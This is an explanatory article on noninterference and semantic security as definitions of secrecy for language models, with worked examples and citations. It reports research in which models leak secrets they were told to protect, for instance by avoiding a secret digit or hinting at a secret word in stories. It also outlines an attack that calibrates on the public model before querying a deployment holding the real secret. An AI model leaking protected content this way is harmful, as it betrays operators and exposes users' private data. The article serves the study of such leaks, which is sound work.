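# Formal definitions of secrecy for learned models: noninterference, semantic security and what they can guarantee

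## What it would mean for a trained model not to reveal something

A formal definition of secrecy specifies what it takes for a system to keep something hidden from the people who use it. The two best known are noninterference, developed for programs, and semantic security, developed for ciphers. Noninterference requires that what an observer sees be the same whatever the secret is. Semantic security requires that no efficient observer learn anything about the secret from the output that it could not have worked out without the output. Both definitions might also apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which people constantly expect to keep secrets. A business puts private instructions ahead of a customer's first message. A personal assistant has access to its owner's calendar and passwords. A hospital trains a model on patient records, and a developer wants a model never to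 explain how to make a nerve agent. In each case someone wants the model "not to reveal X", where X is some value, record or fact, but that phrase is vague.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says that the assistant must not quote confidential content or pass it on in any paraphrased or structural form from which someone could reconstruct it (OpenAI, October 2025 version). A refusal should also reveal nothing about that content. Because these rules limit what a reader can infer, nobody can test whether a model follows them by searching its output for the secret.

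Three properties are easy to confuse. A model does not *say* X if X never appears in its output, verbatim or paraphrased. It does not *reveal* X if reading its output does not help anyone guess X. It does not *know* X if no one could recover X from its weights (the numbers that training sets) or from the text it is working from.

A model can reveal something without saying it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a second model, shown two stories and a secret word, could often pick the story written by a model that had been given that word.

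A model can know much more than it reveals. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) paired correct answers to factual questions with plausible wrong ones, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. It compared scores based on the probabilities that a model assigns to words with scores from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On about 1,700 questions and three models with public weights, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add the right answer to the candidates in these cases, so the classifier recognized the answer but did not produce it. The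 difference between recognizing and producing hardly matters for a secret with few possible values, because an observer can list them all as candidates.

### A model as a randomized function

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function *M* that takes a prompt *p* and a context *c* and returns a probability distribution over responses. The prompt is the user's request. The context is everything else the model has in front of it, such as hidden instructions, files, stored notes and the earlier turns of a conversation. An answer *r* is one draw from the distribution *M*(*p*, *c*), so the same request can produce a different answer the next time. Any dependence on a secret is therefore a property of the whole distribution, and a single answer can look innocent whatever that distribution is.

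The function itself comes out of training. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy definitions for machine learning, write *T* for the training algorithm, which takes a dataset *S* and returns the weights θ. Training usually has randomness of its own, because it starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same dataset give two different models. Put together, the chain runs as follows:

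world → data *S* → weights θ, drawn from *T*(*S*) → answer *r*, drawn from *M*<sub>θ</sub>(*p*, *c*)

The context enters only at the last step. X can be in the context, in the data or in the world that the data describes.

### Three places for a secret

A secret in the context is the easiest kind to handle. It fills a slot in the text, such as the line of a notes file that holds a bank PIN. A tester can write 4821 in the slot, then 7730, keep the weights and everything else fixed, and compare the two distributions of answers to see whether *M*(*p*, *c*) changes with the content of the slot.

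Even this case is difficult, because sometimes the secret is that an item is there at all. Fairoze and colleagues also tried to tell from a model's routine messages whether a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, was among those stored about a user. Free text is harder still. A four-digit PIN has ten thousand possible values, but nobody can list every text that could have replaced a confidential memo, so it is unclear across which alternatives the model's answers should stay the same.

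A training record affects a model through its weights, and a tester cannot remove it from a finished model. To measure the record's effect, someone has to retrain on *S*′, the dataset without that record, and compare *T*(*S*) with *T*(*S*′). Because training is random, this is also a comparison of distributions, here over models. In membership inference, as Salem and colleagues define it, an observer tries to find out whether a given record was in the data. In attribute inference, the observer has part of a record and tries to infer the rest. Revealing membership alone can do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain infection, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis.

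Whether a record is absent from the training data also depends on how absence is defined. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half a model could complete exactly from the first. They deleted these passages from the data and trained again from scratch, but the new model still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages, such as runs of counting, were predictable. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. A model can therefore produce text that, by a common definition, was never in its training data, and a definition of secrecy for records has to specify whether that counts as revealing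 a record.

A fact about the world may belong to no single record. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from models, gives the example of a company's chief executive. Even after a developer erases the statement that a certain person holds the post, the model may retain that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. The fact need not have been in the data at all. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then state that the city was Paris, by combining those distances with the geography it had learned in earlier training.

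Substituting a different value works for a PIN, but it has no clear meaning for a fact such as where Paris is. If Paris were somewhere else, maps, timetables and histories would differ too, and a tester can't tell which of these to hold fixed. The observer may also know the fact already or be able to look it up, in which case what matters is how much the model adds.

### Who is observing

The same model can reveal a secret to one observer but not to another, depending on what each can see. An observer with black-box access sends prompts and reads answers, while one with white-box access also sees the weights. In the experiments of Fairoze and colleagues, the black-box observer sees only sampled text, but some services also return the probabilities of individual words, which reveal far more per query. An observer may also time the answers. Chong's lecture slides, *Language-Based Security*,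 account for such differences by defining a "view", a function from the system's whole history to what the attacker can see, including running time or power consumption if the attacker can measure them. The distribution *M*(*p*, *c*) covers only text, so a guarantee about it does not cover leaks through timing.

How much white-box access helps an observer depends on the secret. For a training record, it is the strongest position available, since only the weights carry a trace of the record. For a secret in someone else's context, such as a PIN, it does not reveal the secret directly, but it lets the observer compute how the model would answer for every possible PIN. A black-box observer can learn part of this by experimenting. In the attack that Fairoze and colleagues describe, the observer writes contexts with made-up secrets, sends them to the public model and records how the answers vary.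 The observer then sends *k* queries to the deployment that holds the real secret. A limit on queries to that deployment does not restrict the earlier experiments on the public model.

Computing power matters because some outputs depend on a secret in ways that nobody can exploit in practice. A message encrypted under a key much shorter than the message depends on the original text, and an observer with unlimited time could try every key, but an observer with a real computer can't tell it from random noise. Cryptographers therefore limit the observer's computation in their definitions. Salem and colleagues found that most of the comparable definitions for machine learning set no such limit, which makes them harder to satisfy.

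How much a model reveals about an attribute depends on how well an observer could guess it without the model. If the attribute can take only one value, the observer always guesses correctly but learns nothing. Success can therefore be measured by the observer's *advantage*, (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *s* is the probability of a correct guess with the model's help and *g* is the probability without it. For example, if 90% of the patients in a dataset are smokers, an observer who knows this can guess right 90% of the time without the model. If access to the model raises that to 92%, nearly all of the observer's success still comes from prior knowledge, and the advantage is 0.02 / 0.1, or 0.2.

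Observers also differ in how well they know the system. Chong notes that noninterference typically assumes an attacker who knows the program's code. The equivalent for a language model is an observer who knows how the distribution of answers changes with the secret. An observer can approximate that knowledge by making practice queries.

### Prior, posterior and total variation distance

The *prior* probability of a value of X is the probability that an observer gives it before seeing any output, and the *posterior* is the probability after. Take an assistant that answers press enquiries for a company and must keep quiet about whether a merger is under way. A journalist asks whether the company will hire next year, and the assistant answers with these probabilities:

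| Answer | If there is a merger | If there is no merger |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "No" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Too early to say" | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A journalist who gave the merger a probability of 0.5 and then hears "too early to say" should raise it to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior by the probability of the answer under that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the same journalist, the posterior is about 0.44 after a "yes" and stays at 0.5 after a "no". A more sceptical journalist, with a prior of 0.1, would rise only to about 0.14 after "too early to say". That answer multiplies the odds on a merger by 1.5 for both journalists, because the factor depends on the assistant and not on the journalist.

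To describe the assistant without reference to any one answer or any one journalist's prior, compare the two columns. The *total variation distance* between two distributions *P* and *Q* is half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*r*</sub> |*P*(*r*) − *Q*(*r*)|

Here the total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, which is 0.1. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no answer can occur under both. An observer who thinks the two cases equally likely, sees one answer and guesses as well as possible will be right with probability ½ + ½ TV, here 0.55, and no amount of computing power improves on that. The best observer's advantage equals the total variation distance.

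The bound holds for one answer. If the journalist can ask the question *k* times and the answers are independent draws, the distance between the two distributions of whole transcripts can grow to at most *k* times the distance for one answer. A distance of 0.1 therefore gives little protection if the number of questions is unlimited, because after ten questions the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, and no longer guarantees anything.

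### The secret digit

Suppose the operator of a simpler assistant draws a digit X uniformly from 0 to 9, writes it into the assistant's context and adds an instruction to protect it. When a user asks for a random digit, the assistant picks one of the other nine digits with equal probability, independently each time. The user knows this rule but not X, so the prior probability of each value is 1/10. If X = *x*, the assistant answers *x* with probability 0 and each other digit with probability 1/9.

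The rule idealizes a behavior of real models. Fairoze and colleagues gave commercial models holding a secret number prompts such as "Pick a random digit from 0 to 9". Many of these models tend to avoid the number they are protecting, which the researchers call suppression. Actual models do this less completely and less evenly than the assistant here.

Suppose an assistant has a secret digit X and answers only with other digits. A search of its transcripts for X would never find a violation, but a user who reads a 4 learns that X is not 4, and every other answer likewise rules out a digit. If the assistant instead picked uniformly among all ten digits, it would write X about a tenth of the time, but the user would learn nothing about X because the answers would have the same distribution for every value of X.

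## Noninterference: the output must not depend on the secret

Noninterference rules out leaks like the secret-digit assistant's by requiring that the observer see the same thing whatever the secret is. Computer scientists developed the idea for computers shared by people with and without clearance for secret files. An access rule can stop an uncleared user from opening a file, but a program that is allowed to read the file can still let its contents affect what that user sees. Sabelfeld and Myers point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003) that access control and encryption do not directly address this problem.

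### Deleting one group's commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a computer as a machine with users, commands, states and outputs. It starts in a fixed initial state. When user *u* gives command *c* in state *s*, the machine moves to state *do*(*s*, *u*, *c*). In state *s*, user *u* sees *out*(*s*, *u*), such as a screen or a listing. A history *w* is a sequence of (user, command) pairs, and view<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) is what *u* sees after the machine has carried out all of *w*.

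Now take a group *G* whose activity is secret and a group *G*′ that must learn nothing about it. Let *P*<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) be the history *w* with every command from a member of *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with *G*′ if, for every history *w* and every user *u* in *G*′,

view<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) = view<sub>*u*</sub>(*P*<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*))

Suppose Alice handles confidential files and shares an empty disk of 100 blocks with Bob, who has no clearance. Alice saves a file of 30 blocks, then Bob checks how much space is free and sees 70. Bob would have seen 100 if Alice had not saved the file, so Alice interferes with Bob, even though he cannot open the file or see its name. In a similar example from Goguen and Meseguer, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create, change or delete it do not interfere with a user. The machine must then always report to that user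 that the file does not exist.

The test compares Alice's activity with no activity, but it also covers what she typed. If Alice had saved a different file at the same moment, deleting either command would leave the same history. Bob's view in each case must equal his view after that shorter history, so the two views must equal each other.

Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of such assertions. Under this definition, the military rule that information must not flow downward is a list of assertions such as "users with top-secret clearance do not interfere with users below it", with one for each pair of levels.

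The definition protects only what users type in. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* list as an implicit assumption that the initial state contains nothing sensitive. A machine that starts with a secret file on its disk could print the file for everyone and still pass, because no user command entered the secret and so there is none to delete. A model trained on a confidential record could likewise reveal it and pass, because the record shaped the weights before any user typed anything.

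### Comparing two starting states

For programs, researchers put the secret in the starting state instead. A program works on a *store*, which gives each variable a value, and its author labels each variable public or secret. Two stores σ₁ and σ₂ are equivalent to the observer, written σ₁ ≈ σ₂, if they agree on every public variable. A program *C* turns a starting store σ into a final store *C*(σ), and it satisfies noninterference if, for all σ₁ and σ₂,

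σ₁ ≈ σ₂ implies *C*(σ₁) ≈ *C*(σ₂)

Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, applies this to four short programs, in which *h* is secret and *l* is public:

| Program | Satisfies noninterference? |
|---|---|
| *l* := *h* + 1 | No |
| *h* := *l* + 1 | Yes |
| if *l* = 0 then *h* := *h* + 1 else *l* := *l* + 1 | Yes |
| if *h* = 0 then *h* := *h* + 1 else *l* := *l* + 1 | No |

The last program never copies *h* into *l*, but if *l* starts at 0 and *h* is 0 or 1, *l* ends up equal to *h*. Anyone looking only for statements that copy the secret would miss this leak.

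A single run is not enough to show that a program violates noninterference. If *l* ends at 1, it might also have ended at 1 for a different *h*. A requirement on sets of runs, such as this one, is called a hyperproperty, and it is harder to check than a requirement that each run meets or breaks by itself.

The program form fits a trained model better than the deletion test does, because the weights and the context can count as part of the starting state. For example, two contexts that differ only in a PIN are equivalent stores.

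### Equal distributions

Neither definition works as it stands for a system that makes random choices, because two runs can differ even when the secret is the same. One might ask instead that the *set* of possible outputs be the same for every secret. In *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language* (1999), Volpano and Smith show with a small example why that is too weak. Let *x* be a secret that is 0 or 1, let *y* be public, and let two threads (parts of a program that take turns running) do the following:

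- Thread A: if *x* = 1, do a slow task twice. Then set *y* to 1.
- Thread B: do the slow task once. Then set *y* to 0.

The thread that finishes last determines the final value of *y*. If the threads may run in any order, *y* can end at 0 or 1 for either value of *x*, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on *x*. But a real scheduler might flip a coin at each step to decide which thread runs. If the task is long, thread A then almost always finishes last when *x* = 1 and first when *x* = 0, so the program almost always copies *x* into *y*. Even when the "slow" task is a single empty step, *y* ends at 1 with probability 13/16 if *x* = 1 and 1/2 if *x* = 0.

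Volpano and Smith therefore require that the joint probability distribution of the final public values be the same for all initial secret values. Gray (1992) had already given a probabilistic version of Goguen and Meseguer's definition for computer systems in general. For a language model, write *c*[*x*] for a context in which the secret slot holds *x* and everything else is fixed. Probabilistic noninterference then requires, for every prompt *p*, every context *c* and every two possible secrets *x* and *x*′,

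*M*(*p*, *c*[*x*]) = *M*(*p*, *c*[*x*′])

where the two sides are probability distributions over answers. Equivalently, the total variation distance between them is 0.

If an answer is equally probable under every secret, then by Bayes' rule it leaves every observer's posterior equal to their prior. The guarantee also holds across a whole conversation, provided that the model carries over no hidden notes that depend on the secret. Earlier turns are part of the context, so if the equation holds for every context, each new answer has the same distribution under *x* as under *x*′, and so does the whole transcript. The distance therefore stays at 0 however many questions an observer asks, even if they choose each one based on the previous answers.

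The secret-digit assistant fails. When the secret is 3, it answers 3 with probability 0 and 7 with probability 1/9, and when the secret is 7, these two probabilities change places. Every other digit has probability 1/9 in both cases. The total variation distance is therefore

½ (1/9 + 1/9) = 1/9

An observer who knows that the secret is either 3 or 7, and thinks them equally likely, can guess right with probability 5/9 after one answer. After *k* answers, the observer still can't tell which it is only if neither 3 nor 7 has appeared, which happens with probability (8/9)<sup>*k*</sup>. The distance between the two transcript distributions is thus 1 − (8/9)<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 0.69 after ten answers and 0.99 after forty. The assistant that picks uniformly among all ten digits satisfies noninterference.

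Real language models will rarely satisfy noninterference exactly. A model computes each word from everything in its context, so changing the secret will usually shift some probability slightly, perhaps in the ninth decimal place. A practical requirement has to allow a small distance between the output distributions for each answer, and the number of questions then matters again because these distances can add up.

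### Nondeducibility

Nondeducibility, a weaker requirement that David Sutherland proposed in 1986, concerns only what the observer can rule out. Every possible observation must be compatible with every possible secret. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) describes this in terms of possible worlds, each a complete account of one way the system might run. Let *g*(*w*) be what the observer sees in world *w* and *h*(*w*) the secret in that world. No information flows if, for any worlds *w* and *w*′, there is a world *w*″ with *g*(*w*″) = *g*(*w*) and *h*(*w*″) = *h*(*w*′).

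The secret-digit assistant fails this test too, since an answer of 4 is incompatible with a secret of 4. Halpern and O'Neill's own example passes it and yet leaks almost everything. Bob types a word chosen uniformly from a list of *n*. With probability 1 − ε the system shows the word to Alice, but with probability ε a cosmic ray strikes and the system shows Alice a random word from the list instead. Alice can never rule out any word, because there might have been a cosmic ray. But the probability that Bob typed the word on the screen is

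1 − ε(*n* − 1)/*n*

With 10,000 words and ε = 0.01, seeing the word raises the probability Alice assigns to Bob having typed it from 0.0001 to about 0.99. The system satisfies nondeducibility but fails probabilistic noninterference badly, because for any two words Bob might type, the distributions of what Alice sees are 1 − ε = 0.99 apart.

This weakness makes nondeducibility useless for language models. A model normally gives every possible next word a positive probability, so any answer can follow any secret unless the operator cuts off the unlikely words. A model that recites a password on request would satisfy nondeducibility, because it would have a tiny chance of reciting the same characters if it held a different password.

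According to the Purdue notes, the two older definitions, noninterference and nondeducibility, are equivalent for a deterministic system with one secret user and one public user. They can differ when there is a second secret user. In the notes' example, one secret user writes a message and another supplies a string of random bits. The system flips each message bit where the random bit is 1 and sends the result to a public user. Goguen and Meseguer's test rejects this cipher because deleting the message changes the output. Nondeducibility accepts it, and would still accept it if the second user's bits were 0 in 99% of cases, even though the public user would then see a nearly clean copy of the message. The probabilistic definition sensibly accepts the cipher when the random bits are fair, because the output is then uniformly random whatever the message, and rejects it when they are lopsided.

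### Secrecy as the absence of knowledge

All of these definitions compare outputs, but people who want to keep a secret care about what others know. Halpern and O'Neill connect the two by saying that an observer *knows* a fact if it is true in every situation compatible with what the observer has seen. A fact depends only on the secret if the secret determines whether it is true. If the secret is a digit X, "X is even" and "X is not 4" are such facts. Halpern and O'Neill prove that no observation rules out any value of the secret if and only if the observer never knows any such fact, except those true of every possible secret, such as "X is less than 10". In the probabilistic version, the observer must assign each such fact the same probability whatever the system does.

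This explains why the equation between distributions deserves to be called secrecy, and it also answers a worry about priors. A developer who writes a specification does not know how likely observers think each secret is, and different observers will disagree. Halpern and O'Neill therefore consider what *evidence* an observation provides. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and it always lands heads, that is strong evidence for a double-headed coin over a fair one, even if nobody can say how likely a double-headed coin was to begin with. An observation is no evidence about a secret if it has the same probability under every value, which is the equation for *M* above. Halpern and O'Neill show that the absence of evidence is equivalent to secrecy under every prior, so long as what the observer chooses to do is independent of the secret. (They also assume that the observer remembers everything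 it has seen or that the system runs to a shared clock.)

Framing the definition in terms of facts also makes it adjustable. A designer can take facts that depend on the secret off the list if they don't mind users learning them. The designer can also protect only part of what the system holds. In a chatbot, for example, the context includes the user's own question, which the user already knows, so only the secret slot needs protection.

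This definition of knowledge assumes that an observer knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so anyone who could decrypt a memo given unlimited time would count as knowing its contents. Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing knowledge with what an observer with limited computing power can work out, as cryptographers do in semantic security.

### Timing, correlation and secrets that the system makes

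Goguen and Meseguer assume that the function *out* includes everything the machine reveals to a user, so the guarantee covers only what is counted as output. Equal distributions over texts have equal distributions over lengths, so the length of an answer reveals nothing extra to an observer who reads the text. But the time an answer takes is not a function of its text. Suppose an assistant always replies "I can't discuss that", but takes three seconds if its files contain a memo on the subject and one second if they do not. The distributions of text are identical, but anyone who times the reply learns whether the memo exists. To prevent this, the equation has to hold for pairs of text and time. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) makes the same adjustment by counting any use of resources that a user can detect as output.

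Whether a program finishes is an extreme case of timing. The formula in Chong's lectures compares only runs that end, so a program that loops forever when the secret is 1 and stops when it is 0 satisfies it, even though an observer who waits long enough can make a good guess at the secret. Volpano and Smith repair their two-thread program by making the step that depends on the secret run without interruption, so that the other thread cannot detect how long it took, but someone timing the whole program from outside still might. The requirement can be easier to meet when the observer sees less. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection may see only the length of each message, and padding every answer to the same length would keep the secret from that observer even if the text depended on it.

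Noninterference limits what the secret itself contributes to the output, but not what a user can infer about the secret from permitted information correlated with it. For example, a hospital assistant's user may be allowed to see a patient's medicines but not the diagnosis. The user sees metformin on the list and asks what it is for, and the assistant replies that doctors mostly prescribe it for type 2 diabetes. The reply would be the same whatever diagnosis was on file, so it satisfies noninterference, but the user can now guess the diagnosis. Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not deal with forbidden information that people infer from permitted information.

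Nobody can therefore test for noninterference by looking for correlations in real conversations. Across real patients, answers that mention diabetes would correlate with diagnoses of diabetes even without a violation. The tester has to change the diagnosis and keep the medicines the same, even if no real patient would have the resulting record. McLean's example is an audit file, a secret log in which the system must record each value before writing it to a public file. The log predicts the public file perfectly, but the value came from a public user and would have been the same whatever secret users did. McLean concludes that a breach requires causal as well as statistical dependence on the secret.

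McLean also found that the original definition does not cover secrets a system generates itself, a gap that matters more for models than it did for the machines of 1990. A program that generates cryptographic keys may take only public input. It then has no secret input to delete, so it could publish every key it makes without violating Goguen and Meseguer's definition. McLean's remedy is to treat the program itself as a secret input. A language model can likewise infer something that nobody gave it, such as a person's home town from a set of public posts. The context then contains no secret input to vary, and treating the weights as the secret input requires deciding which other weights to compare them with.

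### The objection that it forbids too much

Many assistants are given access to a secret so that they can use it. Noninterference allows this as long as what other people see does not depend on the secret. An assistant may therefore read its owner's calendar aloud to the owner. It may even act on secrets at a stranger's request. McLean notes that the definition lets an uncleared user order the machine to copy one secret file over another, provided that nothing the user sees depends on the contents. The usual access rules would forbid that command.

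But suppose a colleague asks the assistant whether its owner is free on Thursday at three. Any helpful answer depends on the calendar, so giving one violates noninterference. Volpano and Smith similarly observe that downloaded programs often need sensitive data to be useful at all. McLean calls noninterference too strong in general, since most operators are willing to let users see how much storage is free or whether a device is busy. Halpern and O'Neill say the strictest version of secrecy, in which the observer can never rule out any state of the other party, is too strong for almost any imaginable system.

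Pucella gives the example of a login screen, which violates noninterference just by revealing that a wrong password is wrong. With a four-digit PIN, someone who tries 4821 and fails has ruled out one of ten thousand possibilities. Yet for that query, the distance between the outputs for a PIN of 4821 and a PIN of 7730 is 1, the largest possible, because the screen accepts the guess in the first case and rejects it in the second. The distance would also be 1 for a screen that displayed the PIN. Noninterference rejects both screens without distinguishing between them, although the second reveals far more.

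The objection is stronger for training data. Noninterference then requires that *T*(*S*) = *T*(*S*′) whenever *S* and *S*′ differ in one record, where *T* is the training algorithm and the equation is between distributions over weights. A developer can meet this requirement for one particular record by leaving that record out. But an algorithm that meets it for every record learns nothing from its data, because all the records can be replaced one at a time without changing the distribution. A hospital's model would have the same distribution over weights whether the hospital trained it on real patients' records or on an equal number of blank forms.

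Defenders of noninterference mostly accept this and treat it as a baseline, to which a policy adds exceptions. Goguen and Meseguer allowed such exceptions from the start. Their assertions can cover only some commands, so a policy can state that Alice does not interfere with Bob except through a command to publish a file. An assertion can also be conditional, for example applying only until an official declassifies the file. In the calendar example, the exception would let the answer depend on whether the owner is free at the hour in question. For any two calendars that agree about that hour, the colleague must still get answers with the same distribution.

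Pucella observes that it is generally hard to say exactly which information a system should withhold, and easier to demand that it release none. Also, if a list of forbidden facts omits one, the system may reveal it, whereas a forgotten exception to noninterference only makes the assistant less helpful, and a user is likely to complain.

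## Semantic security: no efficient observer learns more than it could without the model

Noninterference must hold even against observers with unlimited computing power, so ordinary encryption, which such observers could break, does not satisfy it. Semantic security has to hold only against observers with realistic computing power, so a good cipher can meet it. Those observers must still learn nothing beyond what they could have worked out anyway.

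### Hiding every property of a message

The definition comes from Goldwasser and Micali's work on public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt (*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, 1982). The ciphers of the time always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, so an observer who suspected that a message was either "yes" or "no" could encrypt both words and see which result matched. Even a function that nobody can invert may reveal part of its input. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to recover *x* from *g*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *p* for a suitable large prime *p*, but anyone can find out whether *x* is even. In a card game played over the telephone, a one-bit leak like this could reveal a card's color.

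Their definition therefore covers every yes-or-no question about the message that is easy to answer from the message. For each question, an observer who always gives the likelier answer is right with some probability *p*. A cipher is ε-secure if no efficient observer who sees the ciphertext can answer any such question correctly with probability greater than *p* + ε.

No deterministic public-key cipher meets this definition, because the ciphertext reveals whether the message encrypts to an even number, and that is an easy question about the message. Goldwasser and Micali made encryption random. The recipient publishes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. For each bit, the sender transmits either a random square modulo *N* or a random non-square of a kind that looks the same. The recipient can use the primes to tell them apart, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so without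 the primes. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any efficient method for answering an easy question about the message noticeably better with the ciphertext than without it could be turned into an efficient test for squares.

Later versions cover any function of the message, not just yes-or-no questions. Reyzin, in *Encryption*, a set of lecture notes, compares two experiments:

- An efficient algorithm *A* receives the public key, an encryption of a message *m*, the length of *m* and some side information *h*(*m*). It tries to output *f*(*m*).
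- An efficient algorithm *B* receives only the length and *h*(*m*). It also tries to output *f*(*m*).

The cipher is semantically secure if for every *A* there is a *B* such that, for all choices of *f*, *h* and the distribution of messages, *A* succeeds at most negligibly more often than *B*. *f*(*m*) could be the whole message, its third word or whether it mentions a merger, and *h*(*m*) is what the observer already knows. *B*, the simulator, receives the message's length because encryption can't hide it.

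"Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined relative to a *security parameter* *k*, a number that the designer can raise, such as the length of the key in bits. An algorithm, which may be randomized, is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in *k*, such as *k*³. A quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*Q*(*k*) for every positive polynomial *Q*, so 2<sup>−*k*</sup> is negligible and 1/*k*<sup>10</sup> is not. If an attack has a negligible chance of success, repeating it a polynomial number of times still gives only a negligible chance. The definition has to allow some chance of failure because an observer who guesses a 128-bit key at random is right with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>.

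### The indistinguishability game and the dummy message

Checking a cipher against every possible *f* would be infeasible. Goldwasser and Micali also gave a second definition, indistinguishability, based on a game. The observer names two messages of equal length. A referee flips a fair coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the observer the ciphertext, and the observer guesses which message it contains. The cipher passes if no efficient observer guesses correctly with probability more than ½ plus a negligible amount. The observer's advantage is twice the amount by which its probability of guessing correctly exceeds ½.

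Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, proved that these two definitions are equivalent to each other and to a third by Yao, and took this as evidence that the formalization was right. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, give a short proof of one direction. Suppose an observer can tell encryptions of *m*₀ and *m*₁ apart, and the sender sends *m*₀ or *m*₁ with equal probability. The observer can then compute the function that is 0 for *m*₀ and 1 for *m*₁ better with the ciphertext than without it.

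The other direction needs a simulator. *B* has no ciphertext to show to *A*, so it makes a fake. It generates its own keys, encrypts a dummy message of the right length, such as a string of zeros, runs *A* on the result and repeats *A*'s output. Suppose *A* finds *f*(*m*) with probability *a* from the real ciphertext and with probability *b* from the fake. Someone could then play the game with *m* and the dummy as the two candidates. The player runs *A* on the ciphertext and answers "*m*" if *A* outputs *f*(*m*) and "dummy" otherwise. (The player chose *m*, so *f*(*m*) can be fixed in advance.) This is right with probability

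½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

If no efficient player can exceed ½ + δ, then *a* − *b* is at most 2δ. The simulator does nearly as well as the observer, although it has only an encryption of zeros.

### A dummy secret in the context

The same argument works for a language model with a secret *x* in its context. The simulator writes a dummy secret *x*₀ in the slot, answers each of the observer's prompts *p* with a draw from *M*(*p*, *c*[*x*₀]), and at the end repeats the observer's conclusion. If no efficient observer can tell the real secret from the dummy with probability above ½ + δ, then talking to the real assistant raises the chance of finding any property of the secret by at most 2δ.

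The simulator is only a standard of comparison, and nobody has to run it. It receives the rest of the context, so the dummy must replace every copy of the secret. If a PIN also appears in an old email further down and is not replaced there, the simulator has the PIN too, and an assistant that reads the email aloud would count as secure.

A small bound can also allow a large relative gain when the secret is hard to guess. Without the model, an observer guesses a random four-digit PIN with probability 0.0001. A bound of 2δ = 0.01 allows that probability to rise to 0.0101, about a hundredfold increase.

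The secret-digit assistant loses the game quickly. If the candidates are 3 and 7, an observer who waits for one of them to appear guesses correctly with probability ½ + 1/18, or about 0.56, after one question and about 0.95 after twenty. This strategy needs almost no computation, so restricting the game to efficient observers does not help the assistant.

A simulator does much worse than the observer here. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, and the observer guesses at random among the digits that have not appeared. After twenty answers from the real assistant, the guess is correct with probability about 0.65. With a simulator that holds a dummy digit, the same strategy usually names the dummy and finds the real secret one time in ten. Even a single answer from the real assistant gives some information about a property of the secret, such as whether it is odd.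 If the answer is 4, five of the nine remaining candidates are odd, so the probability that the secret is odd rises from 1/2 to 5/9.

### An encrypted secret in the weights

A thought experiment shows how semantic security differs from noninterference. A developer encrypts a confidential memo of 1,000 characters under a random 128-bit key, destroys the key and stores the ciphertext in a block of weights that the network never uses. The weights then depend on the memo, although the model's answers don't. If the key is the only source of randomness, each memo has at most 2<sup>128</sup> possible ciphertexts, a tiny share of all strings of that length. The distributions over weights for almost any two memos are therefore about as far apart as possible, and an observer with unlimited time could try every key until one produced readable text. The weights violate noninterference about as badly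 as if the developer had stored the memo in plain text.

The weights still satisfy semantic security. The simulator stores an encryption of 1,000 zeros under a key of its own, and an efficient observer who could distinguish this from the encrypted memo would have broken the cipher. (If the key were as long as the memo and the developer used it only once, the ciphertext could be uniformly random whatever the memo, and the weights would satisfy noninterference too.) The guarantee doesn't cover observers with a copy of the key, who can read the memo. If someone breaks the cipher in ten years, the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

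Researchers on program security have built this distinction into noninterference itself. Laud (2001), in *Semantics and Program Analysis of Computationally Secure Information Flow*, calls a secret input recoverable if an efficient algorithm that sees the public results can guess some easily computed property of it noticeably better than any efficient algorithm that sees nothing. A program is secure if its secret is not recoverable, so it may publish an encrypted secret if the encryption is randomized. Courant, Ene and Lakhnech, in *Computationally sound typing for Non-Interference*, point out that deterministically encrypted data is not safe to treat as public. For example, a program that encrypts two salaries deterministically under one key reveals whether they are equal.

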